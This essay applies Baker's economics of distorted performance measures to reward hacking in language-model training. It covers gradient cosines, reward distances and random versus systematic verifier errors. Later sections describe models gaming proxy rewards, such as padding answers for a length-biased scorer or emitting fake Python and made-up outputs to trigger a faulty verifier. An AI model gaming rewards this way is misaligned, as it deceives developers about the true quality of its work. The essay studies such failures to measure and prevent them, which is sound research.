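Surplus is a parabola in b that starts at zero, peaks at b* and returns to zero at 2b*. With a noiseless measure and a cosine of 0.5, the best rate is 0.5 and the break-even rate is 1. At b = 1 the worker produces true value of 0.5 at an effort cost of 0.5, so surplus is zero. At b = 1.5 he produces 0.75 at a cost of 1.125, a loss of 0.375. The firm bears this loss because the worker takes the job only if salary and bonus together cover his effort cost.

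A bonus rate of 1 would be optimal for a noiseless, aligned measure whose gradient is as long as true value's, so a firm that overlooks the distortion will choose it. The loss from this mistake depends on the cosine between the two gradients. At a cosine of 0.9, the firm gets 80% of the first-best surplus instead of the 81% it could get at the best rate. At 0.7 it gets 40% instead of 49%, at 0.5 it gets nothing, and below 0.5 it would do better to pay no bonus.

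Setting too high a rate on a noisy measure is also costly, and in this comparison the loss is larger. For the aligned measure with rs = 3, a rate of 1 produces true value of 1, but the worker needs expected pay of 2, made up of 0.5 for his effort and 1.5 for the risk. The firm would probably notice this before anyone signed. With the distorted measure, he asks for only 0.5, and the firm expects the proxy to rise by 1. The contract looks profitable if the firm mistakes the proxy for true value. The proxy then rises by 1, so only a separate check on true value would reveal that the firm got half of what it thought it was buying.

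True value does not fall in any of these cases. It equals b(f·g), so in this linear model it rises with b as long as the cosine is positive, and the loss from overpaying is wasted effort. True value can fall only if the gradients are opposed, the tasks compete so strongly that the cost-adjusted cosine is negative, or the responses change as the worker does more of each action. The linear model leaves out the last possibility.

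### Patents and test scores

Baker applied his two-part description of performance measures to research laboratories, among other employers. Patent counts can mislead there even when no one cheats. A laboratory that pays scientists per patent gives them a reason to work on whatever is easiest to patent, which may be a small variation on an existing product rather than a solution to a hard problem.

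Suppose half of a scientist's ideas are minor and half are important, and he can tell which is which. A little more effort on a minor idea adds 2 to true value and 8 to the patent measure, while on an important idea it adds 8 to true value and 2 to the measure. The cosine between the two gradients is 0.47, and the best incentive rate is also 0.47. At that rate he puts 3.8 units of effort into a minor idea, where the ideal is 2, and 0.9 into an important idea, where the ideal is 8. Every patent is genuine, but he games the measure by working too hard on minor ideas.

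As Kaarbøe and Olsen recount, Baker used distortion to explain why a school system may test its pupils but not use the scores to motivate teachers. A teacher whose pay depends on scores can teach to the test, which raises the scores without raising what the school cares about. Test scores seem to contain information about teaching, and Holmstrom's result suggests that a firm should use any free signal about what a worker did, but that result concerns a worker who, unlike a teacher, can vary only one kind of effort.

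Suppose an hour of ordinary teaching adds 1 to learning and 0.3 to the score, and an hour of test drill adds nothing to learning and 1 to the score. Even with no noise and a teacher who does not mind risk, the best bonus rate is only 0.28, and it recovers 8% of the first-best surplus. Distortion alone therefore justifies a weak bonus, and the cost of running the scheme might rule it out. If drill also competes with teaching for lesson time, the best rate falls further. In the notation of the earlier teacher example, with C₁₁ and C₂₂ both equal to 1, it reaches zero when C₁₂ is 0.3. The school should then leave the score out of teachers' pay altogether, even though the score has no noise and good teaching raises it.

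The score may still be useful for finding pupils who need help, as long as teachers have no reason to drill pupils for the test. Kaarbøe and Olsen add that dropping the bonus may not remove that reason, because teachers may hope that good scores will later earn them a raise or a preferred class.

### When a quieter, distorted measure is better

Baker sees many problems in contract design as trade-offs between distortion and risk. Relative pay is an example. A chain could pay each shop manager on the shop's own profit, or on how much that profit exceeds the average of neighbouring shops. The comparison removes the noise from recessions and bad weather, which affect all the shops. It also distorts incentives a little, because a manager gains when a neighbour does badly and so has less reason to lend staff or pass on a customer.

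Suppose own profit is perfectly aligned with true value and has rs = 1, and comparing shops cuts rs to 0.1. Paying on own profit recovers 50% of the first-best surplus. Paying on a relative measure with a cosine of 0.95 recovers 82%, and the relative measure remains better until its cosine drops below 0.74. If the manager is risk-neutral, noise costs the firm nothing, so own profit is better whenever the relative measure's cosine is below 1.

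The measures in that example differ in noise. Less obviously, a distorted measure can also be better for the firm when both measures have the same signal-to-noise ratio, as an example from Budde shows. The firm values only the first of two tasks, so f = (1, 0). The undistorted measure has the gradient (1, 0) and a noise variance of 1, and the distorted measure has the gradient (1, 1) and a variance of 2, so both have a signal-to-noise ratio |g|²/s of 1. Doing more of one task makes the other easier. Once r exceeds 2, the firm does better with the distorted measure.

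The distorted measure does better because it rewards two tasks that reinforce each other. The same rate therefore produces more effort, so the firm can reduce risk by lowering the rate. At r = 2, where the two measures tie, each recovers only a quarter of the first-best surplus. As the worker becomes more risk-averse, the distorted measure pulls ahead, but it never produces more than about 12.5% more surplus than the aligned one. A firm in that position would probably gain more by reducing the noise than by switching measures.

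A more general objection arises when some tasks are harder for the worker than others. Schnedler (2008), in *When Is It Foolish to Reward for A While Benefiting from B?*, compares aligned measures with unaligned but otherwise identical ones, and finds that the best measure is tilted towards tasks the worker finds easy. At a given signal-to-noise ratio, the aligned measure is best if all tasks are equally hard and do not interact, but generally not if some are harder than others. The proofs are in the 2006 working paper.

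Suppose a firm values two tasks equally, but the marginal cost of effort rises four times as steeply on the first. Every measure has the same signal-to-noise ratio, and the worker is risk-averse enough that rs equals |g|². The aligned measure weights the tasks 1 to 1 and recovers 38% of the first-best surplus. Schnedler's formula gives a best weighting of 2 to 5 in favour of the second task, which recovers 44%. The second task gets more weight because the same weight produces four times as much effort there as on the first, for the same risk in the worker's pay. Schnedler shows that in extreme cases the gradient of the best measure can be almost perpendicular to that of true value.

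The objection depends on risk aversion and on what counts as equally noisy. As r approaches zero, the best weights return to 1 to 1, and at r = 0 the aligned measure recovers everything while the 2-to-5 measure recovers 93%. The usual signal-to-noise ratio doesn't account for how hard the tasks are, so two measures with the same ratio can expose the worker to different amounts of risk for the same useful effort. Schnedler proposes a cost-adjusted ratio, g·M⁻¹g/s in the notation used for unequal costs, and proves that the aligned measure is again best among measures with the same adjusted ratio. Budde explains his example the same way, since the distorted measure there has the higher adjusted ratio.

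Alignment remains the right target for a worker who does not mind risk, and for others if the comparison between measures allows for costs. But costs differ between people. Thiele (2007), in *Task-Specific Abilities in Multi-Task Agency Relations*, shows that the ranking of measures can change with the worker's abilities, so a firm may need to pay two people on different measures for the same job. The signal-to-noise ratio is enough to rank measures only if all their gradients point the same way. Otherwise, Schnedler notes, the designer has to know both what each task is worth to the employer and what it costs the manager. A manager has good reason to misstate his costs, and if he designs the scheme himself, he often does not know the value of each task to his employer.

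## Choosing which gradients to compare in a trained system

Calculating Baker's cosine requires a list of the things a worker can do more of, such as filling different kinds of order. A language model has no working hours to divide, so a developer who wants to copy the calculation has to choose what to list instead. The entries could be qualities of an answer, such as accuracy and length, or the choices open to the system in each situation it may meet. They could also be the model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that training adjusts. The same proxy can have a cosine near 1 on one list and below zero on another.

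### One prompt, three answers

Suppose a model answers a question in one of three ways, each with probability one third. A short correct answer is worth 2 to the developer, a long, partly correct one 0.5, and a short wrong one 0. The reward model overrates length and scores the three answers 1, 2 and 0.

The policy keeps a number for each answer, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax rule, p₁ = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)). Raising z₁ slightly raises p₁ at the rate p₁(1 − p₁) and lowers p₂ and p₃ at the rates p₁p₂ and p₁p₃. Adding up the effects on expected true value gives a simple marginal response for each logit:

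response of expected V to zᵢ = pᵢ (Vᵢ − V̄)

Here V̄ is the policy's current average, and the difference Vᵢ − V̄ is the answer's advantage. The same formula holds for P.

| | Short, correct | Long, partly correct | Short, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value, V (average 0.83) | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Proxy, P (average 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Advantage under V | 1.17 | −0.33 | −0.83 |
| Advantage under P | 0 | 1 | −1 |
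| Gradient of V | 0.39 | −0.11 | −0.28 |
| Gradient of P | 0 | 0.33 | −0.33 |

The dot product of the two gradients is 0.056, and their lengths are 0.491 and 0.471, so the cosine is 0.056 / (0.491 × 0.471), or about 0.24. The gradients match only in making the wrong answer less likely. The proxy neither encourages nor discourages the correct answer, which scores exactly the current average, and it encourages the long answer, which true value would discourage.

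A small training step along the proxy's gradient adds 0.1 to the second logit and subtracts 0.1 from the third, which raises expected true value from 0.833 to 0.848. A step of the same length along true value's gradient would raise it to 0.904.

### Responses to the qualities of an answer

The closest match to Baker's tasks is a list of qualities. If qᵢ is the amount of quality i in an answer, the gradients are wᵢ = ∂V/∂qᵢ and rᵢ = ∂P/∂qᵢ, and the cosine is

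cos θ = Σ wᵢrᵢ / √(Σ wᵢ² × Σ rᵢ²)

In the example, suppose the three answers have accuracy 1, 0.25 and 0, and padding 0, 1 and 0. Then V is 2 × accuracy and P is accuracy + 1.75 × padding, so their gradients are (2, 0) and (1, 1.75), with a cosine of 0.50. If the developer instead counts padding in words, and the long answer has 100 words of it, the proxy's gradient becomes (1, 0.0175) and the cosine rises to almost exactly 1. This is the units problem from Baker's model: the choice of units can hide severe distortion in the reward.

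Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, build this kind of comparison into a model of an AI system that spreads limited effort over many qualities. For a quality that the evaluation covers, their distortion index is

Dᵢ = λ rᵢ/wᵢ + (1 − λ)

where λ measures how far the system follows the evaluation instead of the designer's aims, which it has partly absorbed. A quality that the evaluation leaves out has an index of 1 − λ, the lowest possible. They propose to get rᵢ by differentiating the reward model and wᵢ from experts or user studies.

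The index shows which qualities the evaluation overweights relative to the others. Wang and Huang also claim that the system puts too much effort into any covered quality with an index above 1, but this is not true in general. Suppose the designer gives three qualities a weight of 1 each, the evaluation weights them 2, 5 and 0, and λ is 0.5. The indices are then 1.5, 3 and 0.5. If each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the system puts 20% of its effort into the first, 78% into the second and 2% into the third. The designer wanted a third in each, so the first quality gets too little effort despite its index of 1.5. This happens because effort is limited, so only relative weights matter. A cosine depends only on relative weights, but it cannot show which quality is weighted wrongly.

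The index also requires the designer to put a positive weight on every quality. But padding has a weight of zero in the example, and a developer who prefers concise answers would give it a negative weight.

A list of qualities is useful mainly because it shows a developer what to fix. But someone has to name the qualities in advance, and the reward may respond strongly to one that nobody named. A reward model also reads text and has no separate input for "accuracy" to differentiate, so in practice the developer has to edit answers and see how the score changes. The list also leaves out how easily training can change each quality. Wang and Huang note that formatting is easy to produce and factual accuracy is hard, and that such differences can overturn the ranking their index gives.

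### The angle between two rewards

An agent that takes many steps, such as one repairing a program, meets a series of situations (states) and takes an action in each. The second way to copy Baker's calculation uses how often the agent takes each action in each state. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use the standard name for these frequencies, the occupancy measure:

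η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ × (probability that the agent is in state s at step t and takes action a)

The discount γ, a number below 1, makes later steps count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent faces a failing program at its first two steps. If it runs the tests with probability 0.5 at the first step and 1 at the second, those steps add 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 to the entry for running the tests on a failing program.

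The agent's expected total reward is the sum over all entries of frequency times reward, η·R. This is linear in η, like the value function in Baker's model with many tasks, so a reward function is itself the gradient over visits. The angle between the rewards V and P should then measure distortion, except that the entries of η cannot vary freely. An agent can act in a state only as often as it arrives there, for example. Karwowski and colleagues therefore first project each reward onto the space of possible occupancy measures, an operation written M, and compare what is left:

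cos θ = (MV · MP) / (|MV| |MP|)

They prove that the angle is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. The three-answer example has one state and three actions whose probabilities must sum to 1, so the projection subtracts each reward's plain average. This leaves the two rows of advantages in the table, and the cosine is again 0.24, an angle of 76 degrees.

This angle does not depend on the current policy. If the model came to give the long answer 98% of the time, the angle would still be 76 degrees, because the calculation gives each answer the same weight however often the model gives it. If the angle is below 90 degrees and the starting policy gives every action some probability, following the proxy by the steepest route through the space of visits is guaranteed to raise true value at first. Karwowski and colleagues also use an upper limit on the angle to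 decide when to stop training.

The angle is hard to compute for a language model, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ answers of 20 tokens, so a developer can only sample them and has to decide which ones to include.

Related work measures a distance between reward functions instead of an angle. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, explain why developers should not just train on the proxy and see how the system behaves. Suppose users prefer outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The trained agent will choose A, so the reward will look correct until the agent is used somewhere A is unavailable. There it will choose C, the worst outcome.

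Their measure, called EPIC, first removes potential shaping. This is a pattern of extra rewards that changes the scores along the way without changing which policy is best. Shaping gives each state s a potential Φ(s) and pays γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′. A repair agent might gain a point for opening the right file and lose it for closing the file again. Over a long run, the payments add up to −Φ of the starting state whatever the agent does. EPIC cancels them by adding to each reward R(s, a, s′) the correction

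E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where the capital letters are states and actions drawn at random. It then takes the correlation ρ between the two corrected rewards over a chosen set of transitions, the coverage distribution, and reports √((1 − ρ)/2). This is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. In the three-answer example, with equal weight on each answer, ρ is 0.24 and the distance is 0.62.

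Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits how much true reward is lost by optimising the proxy, even in untested environments. The limit contains a factor of 16K, where K is at least 1 and grows when the coverage distribution gives little weight to the transitions that the optimised policies produce, so the distance must be tiny for the limit to guarantee much. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that with a broad coverage distribution, EPIC may evaluate the reward model on transitions unlike any in its training data, where the model's outputs are unreliable. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the opposite problem, in which the samples cover few of the possible transitions.

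*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduces a family of measures that use a similar method. They reduce each reward to a standard form, divide it by its size, and measure the distance between the results. The standard form removes shaping and differences that average out over chance, so a reward of 1 for a success that comes half the time is equivalent to a reward of 0.5 for each attempt. Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance bounds the worst-case loss from both above and below, and that EPIC does neither under their definition of loss. Computing a STARC distance requires knowing how actions lead to new states, so the result holds only for that environment. Karwowski and colleagues' angle is a STARC measure.

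*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) gives 0.5 as the STARC distance between roughly unrelated rewards, but perpendicular rewards are 0.71 apart if the distance is half the straight-line distance between two rewards of length 1. A reader who took 0.5 as neutral would conclude from the example's 0.62 that V and P are opposed, when their cosine is positive.

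### The cosine between policy gradients

The third list has an entry for each of the model's parameters, written θ. For either reward R, the gradient of the policy's expected reward is

∇J_R = E[A_R(y) ∇ log π(y)]

The average runs over answers y drawn from the policy π, A_R(y) is the answer's advantage under R, and ∇ log π(y) is the change in parameters that would make y more likely. The number to compute is

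cos θ = (∇J_V · ∇J_P) / (|∇J_V| |∇J_P|)

The gradient with respect to the model's parameters is closest to what training does, because training moves the parameters. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, show how to do the calculation in practice. For a small step, the change in expected true reward is about ∇J_V · Δθ, where Δθ is the parameter change from training on the proxy. A developer can get ∇J_V by scoring the same sampled answers with the true reward and repeating the gradient calculation. This requires true scores for a sample of answers and access to the model's parameters, which customers who use a model through an online service don't have.

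Ye and Benton report a statistic that is easier to compute. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in alignment research. Larger Claude models supplied the gold reward. For each prompt, they correlated the advantages under the proxy with those under the gold reward, and they averaged the correlations over prompts. They needed about a thousand scored samples for a clean estimate. Among proxies built in similar ways, they recommend the one with the higher correlation. In the story-writing task, a higher initial correlation often went with better results. But the gold reward sometimes fell in later rounds while the correlation was still positive, so a positive correlation did not guarantee improvement.

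As of October 2026, no paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to report the cosine between a language model's policy gradient under a proxy and its gradient under true value or a gold reward. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) come close in *When Self-Belief Misleads*. They train models on maths problems using majority-vote answers, and define the cosine between the resulting gradient and the one correct answers would give. They prove limits on this cosine, but their main experiments measure accuracy.

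Those experiments give some indirect evidence. Wang, Lu and colleagues replaced the majority answer with the correct one for 20% of the problems, chosen either at random or for having the largest gap between the two sets of advantages. Choosing by the gap raised average accuracy on six maths tests by 2.8 percentage points for a 4-billion-parameter model and by about 4 points for an 8-billion one, but made no difference for the smallest model, which had 1.7 billion.

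*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) measures gradient cosines in language models for eight checkpoints (saved stages of a model). It compares ways of crediting the individual tokens of an answer against a gradient estimated from sampled outcomes of the training reward, so the cosines don't measure agreement with true value. They do show that the calculation is feasible, because each gradient needs only one weighted backward pass, the standard operation for computing gradients. One of the highest cosines, 0.95, is inflated because the two estimates it compares share some of their samples.

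### What sets the number

In Baker's model, the table of effort costs M determines the angle, because the worker's response to pay is M⁻¹g, not g. For a trained system, each choice of list brings in an inner product that plays the same role as M⁻¹. An inner product is a rule for how much each pair of entries counts when two gradients are multiplied together.

For policy gradients, the rule depends on how the model's parameters link its answers. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simple policy in which each answer has a list of features, and answers with similar features rise and fall together in training. Wang, Lu and colleagues show that the same holds for any sample of answers from a larger model. The cosine between the two policy gradients equals

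(A_V · K A_P) / √(A_V · K A_V × A_P · K A_P)

where A_V and A_P are the lists of advantages and K is a square table. Each entry of K shows how much a push towards one answer is also a push towards another. K occupies the same place in this formula as M⁻¹ does in Baker's.

In the three-answer example, the logits were independent, so K had no effect. Now suppose the rewards and probabilities stay the same, but the model treats two of the answers as similar, with an overlap of 0.8, where an answer's overlap with itself is 1.

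| What the two gradients list | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and padding, both scored from 0 to 1 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy from 0 to 1, padding in words | 1.00 |
| Visits, or independent logits | 0.24 |
| Parameters, both partly correct answers and fully correct ones alike | 0.82 |
| Parameters, long answer and wrong answer alike | 0.10 |
| Parameters, both short answers alike | −0.39 |

In the last row, the model has learned to group answers by length. Training on the proxy makes the short wrong answer less likely, which also makes the short correct answer less likely, so true value falls from the first step. In the row with 0.82, the model groups together answers that contain some correct information, so making the long answer more likely also makes the correct one more likely.

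Learning rates also change the rule. A learning rate sets how far a parameter moves for a given gradient, and Adam, the usual training algorithm, in effect gives each parameter its own. If the third logit in the example had a learning rate less than 0.4 times that of the other two, a small step on the proxy would lower true value, even though the cosine of the raw gradients would still be 0.24. A developer who uses Adam should therefore compare true value's gradient with the actual training step, Δθ, as Ye and Benton's formula does, rather than with the proxy's raw gradient.

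Baker's formula also leads to Ye and Benton's correlation, if the penalty for moving away from the starting policy counts as the cost of effort. The usual penalty is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, multiplied by a weight β. For small moves, it is approximately ½β Σ (Δpᵢ)²/pᵢ. This has the same form as Baker's effort costs, and unlikely answers are the expensive ones to expand. Putting it into the cost-adjusted formula gives

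cos θ = E[A_V A_P] / √(E[A_V²] × E[A_P²])

with averages over the policy's own answers. This is the correlation between V and P across the answers to one prompt. Logit gradients weight each answer by the square of its probability instead, so the two measures agree when all answers are equally likely, as in the example, and can differ otherwise.

In contracts, V and P can be highly correlated without being aligned, because shocks outside the worker's control move both. When we compare a trained system's answers to a single fixed prompt, the answers are themselves the actions, so the correlation does measure alignment if training can adjust each answer separately. Pooling answers from different prompts brings the problem back, because answers to easy prompts may score well on both measures whatever the model does.

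*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) gives a case in which this average of products is exact, even for a large step. Suppose the score is a probability of success and developers retrain the policy to imitate those of its own answers that the proxy scores as successful. In a single state, the gain in true success is E[A_V A_P] divided by the proxy's average. Halving the scores in the example turns them into probabilities and gives a gain of 0.042/0.5, or 0.083. The retrained policy would give the correct answer a third of the time, the long one two-thirds and the wrong one never, and its true success rate would rise from 0.417 to 0.5.

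### Where a policy differs from a worker

A policy has no effort cost. The KL penalty is the closest equivalent, but the developer sets its weight and doesn't have to compensate anyone for it, so Baker's surplus share has no fixed meaning here. In the example, cos² θ is 0.058. A developer could read this as 6% of the achievable surplus only by treating the penalty as a real loss, perhaps because a model that moves far from its starting point writes worse.

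Baker's firm also chooses a rate in a model where stronger incentives only move the worker further along the same line. With softmax probabilities, a policy follows a curved path, and where it ends up depends on where it began. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which training on the true reward is not the best choice. A model gives a politically slanted answer with probability 0.9 and a neutral one with probability 0.1, and the user values them at 1 and 2. With a penalty weight of 1, training on those values raises the probability of the neutral answer to only 0.23, while rewards of 0 and 3 raise it to 0.69. In Baker's terms, only the incentive strength changes, because with two answers both rewards point the same way and the second is three times as strong.

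A cosine of 1 gives the best direction for a small step, but with three or more answers a slightly distorted reward can do better over a long run. If rewards must lie between 0 and a cap, Wang, Lin and colleagues prove that the best reward is the full cap for answers above a threshold and 0 for the rest. Take the three answers again, with a cap of 3 and a penalty weight of 1. Rewards of 3, 0.75 and 0, which are proportional to V, produce an expected true value of 1.78. The threshold rewards 3, 0 and 0 have a cosine with V of only 0.97 but produce 1.84. Shang and colleagues find that training without a KL penalty can stall for a long time on a mediocre answer that the policy already favours, so a proxy that scores this answer too low may improve true value faster than the true reward would.

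The cosine also leaves out how strong the reward is. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) finds that a reward model's accuracy and the variance of its scores on the starting policy's answers together help predict how much the gold reward rises in training. If the example's proxy scored the answers 0.1, 0.2 and 0, its cosine would be the same, but the policy would move a tenth as far at each step of plain gradient training. A developer can correct for this by raising the weight on the reward.

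In other respects the developer is better placed than a firm. Wang and Huang point out that an employer usually cannot see how a performance measure responds to what a worker does, whereas a developer can inspect a reward model, differentiate it and change it before anyone uses the trained system. The developer can therefore obtain the proxy's gradient far more easily than a firm could from sales records, but this access does not help with the gradient of true value.

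Gleave and colleagues note that outside benchmarks there is rarely a true reward to compare with. They suggest grouping similar reward models trained by different methods or on different data, and trusting the larger groups more. That is weak evidence if the models learned from similar raters, who may share the same mistakes. They also suggest building one careful stand-in, or gold reward, from a limited number of expensive judgments and comparing other rewards with it. This works because a proxy's distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the gold reward plus the gold reward's distance from the true reward. Angles between gradients follow the same rule. If a gold reward has a cosine of 0.9 with true value, which the developer can't measure, and a proxy has a measured cosine of 0.9 with the gold reward, the proxy's cosine with true value could be as low as 0.62.

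## Separating random from systematic reward errors

A policy in training needs no risk premium, so Baker's view that distortion matters more than noise should hold more firmly for AI systems than for workers. Experiments mostly support this. Random errors tend to slow training, while systematic errors, which recur on the same kind of answer, can halt or undo it. But some systematic errors do almost no harm, and random errors can be harmful when training is short.

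### Why fresh noise leaves the gradient alone

Suppose a scorer returns P(y) + ε for an answer y, where ε is a chance error that averages zero for every answer and takes a new value at each scoring. Training estimates the gradient by sampling answers and multiplying each score by ∇ log π(y). The chance error therefore adds ε ∇ log π(y) to the estimate. For a given answer the second factor is constant and the first averages zero, so

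E[ε ∇ log π(y)] = E[ E[ε | y] ∇ log π(y) ] = 0

The expected gradient is that of P alone, however large the noise. Noise only scatters the individual estimates, and more samples reduce the scatter. Suppose the earlier prompt, with its three equally likely answers, has noise with a standard deviation of 2, as large as the whole range of true values. With one sampled answer, the scatter this adds is about three times as large as true value's gradient. With 1,100 samples, it is a tenth as large as that gradient. The proxy's excess credit for length remains even after a million samples, and the cosine between the proxy's gradient and true value's is still 0.24.

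The argument needs an error that averages zero for each answer, and some common errors do not. For maths and programming, developers often replace the reward model with a verifier, a program or model that marks each answer right (1) or wrong (0). A verifier can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). If its mistakes are random, a right answer scores 1 minus the false-negative rate on average, and a wrong answer scores the false-positive rate. The gap between them is

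J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

Every advantage shrinks to J times its true value, so the expected gradient is also J times the true one. In Baker's terms, the incentive strength falls but the gradient alignment stays at 1.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out the consequences for GRPO, a popular training algorithm. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each and divides by the group's standard deviation. If p is the probability of a wrong answer, it changes at the rate

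−η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the scores. Wrong answers die out if J is positive, stay as common as they were if J is 0, and take over if J is negative. Rad and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B on Python tasks with artificial errors, and found the switch at J = 0 that the formula predicts.

If J is negative, the proxy is distorted by Baker's definition, even if each mistake is random. Wrong answers then score higher on average than right ones, so the proxy's gradient points in exactly the opposite direction to the gradient of true value.

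A positive J below 1 can also lower final accuracy if the developer penalises movement away from the starting policy. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) uses the exact solution for the usual KL penalty. The best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(score/β), where β is the penalty weight, and rescales. Suppose the policy starts at 20% accuracy and β is 0.25. Training with a perfect verifier raises accuracy to 93%. A verifier that errs at random on 20% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones has a J of 0.6 and raises it to only 73%. The developer can undo this loss by cutting β to 0.15, which brings accuracy back to 93%.

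### Why a reward model's errors are usually fixed

A rater who picks the worse of two answers through inattention makes a random mistake, but a reward model trained on that choice turns it into a fixed reward error. Monteiro Paes and colleagues write this error as the proxy reward minus the gold reward, a function of the prompt and the answer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines it with the sign reversed. Because the error is not redrawn each time an answer is scored, E[ε | y] equals the error itself, which stays in the expected gradient.

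Systematic errors can look just like noise in a chart. Suppose a reward model scores a thousand answers to a prompt, and its errors form a bell curve around zero, unrelated to the answers' length, topic or quality. Both the errors and true value have a standard deviation of 1. If the errors changed randomly each time an answer was scored, they would average out, and long training could find the best answer, which is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above average. If each answer's error is fixed, training settles on the answer with the highest sum of value and error, whose true value is typically only about 2.3 standard deviations above average. If the developer scores each answer once, true value (V) and the proxy score (P) have a correlation of 0.71 in both cases, so the correlation cannot distinguish them.

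The example lets training adjust all thousand answers separately, which a real model can't do. If a model treats a hundred answers of similar quality as alike, their probabilities rise and fall together. Their independent errors largely cancel, leaving an average error with a standard deviation of 0.1. An error that all hundred share, perhaps because they contain the same phrase, does not cancel. Fixed errors are therefore most worrying when they are tied to something the policy can easily do more of.

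Rule-based verifiers are usually deterministic, so nearly all their errors are systematic. A language model acting as a judge may give different verdicts on the same answer, so its errors are partly random and partly systematic.

### Experiments with random errors

Work on faulty rewards predates language models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces it to a 2017 paper by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which showed that a few corrupted states can cause nearly the worst possible loss. In 2020, Jingkang Wang, Yang Liu and Bo Li proposed estimators robust to perturbed rewards, and their work already includes the factor J.

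Language models can learn despite many random reward errors. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Ang Lv and colleagues, who reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions while training Qwen2.5-7B. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when trained with correct rewards. Reversing the rewards for half the questions prevented learning, as expected when J = 0.

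*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems, each with three unit tests. In the main experiment, each time a problem came up, every test result for the whole group of answers was reversed with probability p. This reverses every advantage in the group, so the expected signal is 1 − 2p times the clean one. The clean run passed 89.0% of tests late in training. Runs with p up to 0.2 came within 1 point of that, while the loss was about 2 points at 0.3 and much larger from 0.4 upwards. The validation set had only 90 problems, and at p = 0.2 the 95% interval for the change from the clean run went from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

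Plesner and colleagues found that the same share of errors did more damage when it was scattered within groups. At p = 0.1, the best score was 89.1% when they reversed whole groups, 86.4% when they reversed individual answers and 85.4% when they reversed individual tests, against 90.0% in the clean run. The average score of each answer is the same in all three cases, but GRPO rescales each group after the errors have entered. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, the group normally has no effect on training. But if the verifier accepts one of them by mistake, that answer gets an advantage of 2.65, whereas a right answer in a group that is half right gets 1. Any of the wrong answers could be the one accepted, so these pushes still average out, but they add a lot of variance. *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (2025) modifies GRPO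 to reweight advantages and limit such cases. With an assumed error rate of 10%, this method brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Base to 54% accuracy within 50 steps, while ordinary GRPO levelled off at 51–52%.

### Experiments with fixed errors

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and fixed errors on one task. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimals such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, first with a perfect verifier and then with one kind of error added at a time. With the perfect verifier, both models improved from about 20% to about 90% correct.

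| Error added to the verifier | What happened to true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reversed 20% or 50% of verdicts on right answers, or on wrong ones, at random | Rose more slowly, usually to a similar level |
| Rejected right answers written in a common maths format | Rose more slowly, to a similar level |
| Rejected every answer in English | Rose much more slowly |
| Accepted wrong answers close to the right one | Stalled below the clean level |
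| Accepted any answer containing "Certainly" | Stalled at 64.3% |
| Accepted any answer containing "python" | Fell to 0.6% |

The figures for the two trigger words come from Gupta and Joshi, who report 85.6% for the clean run. They also note that OLMo did end lower when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers.

Rewarding the word "python" did so much damage because the model wrote Python-like code that nothing ran and then made up an output, rather than just inserting the word into a sound calculation. "Certainly" usually came before ordinary working, so rewarding it left the arithmetic mostly intact.

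Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a trigger's conditional advantage, the average true advantage of the answers that contain it. Among three-word phrases that were common at the start, those with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse and those with a positive one led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage mostly faded. Gupta and Joshi report that the loss of accuracy follows the conditional advantage multiplied by the trigger's starting frequency. That product is, up to scaling, the average E[A_V × t], where t is 1 if the answer contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. It is also the numerator of Baker's cosine for a reward given only for the trigger.

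The cosine for the whole proxy would have given little warning. Suppose 20% of answers are right, and another 5% are wrong but contain "python". The verifier accepts 25% of answers, and V and P have a correlation of 0.87. Its false-positive rate is about 6%, which would hardly matter if the errors were random. The cosine is high because the trigger is still rare, so a developer would have to measure the cosine again as training continues.

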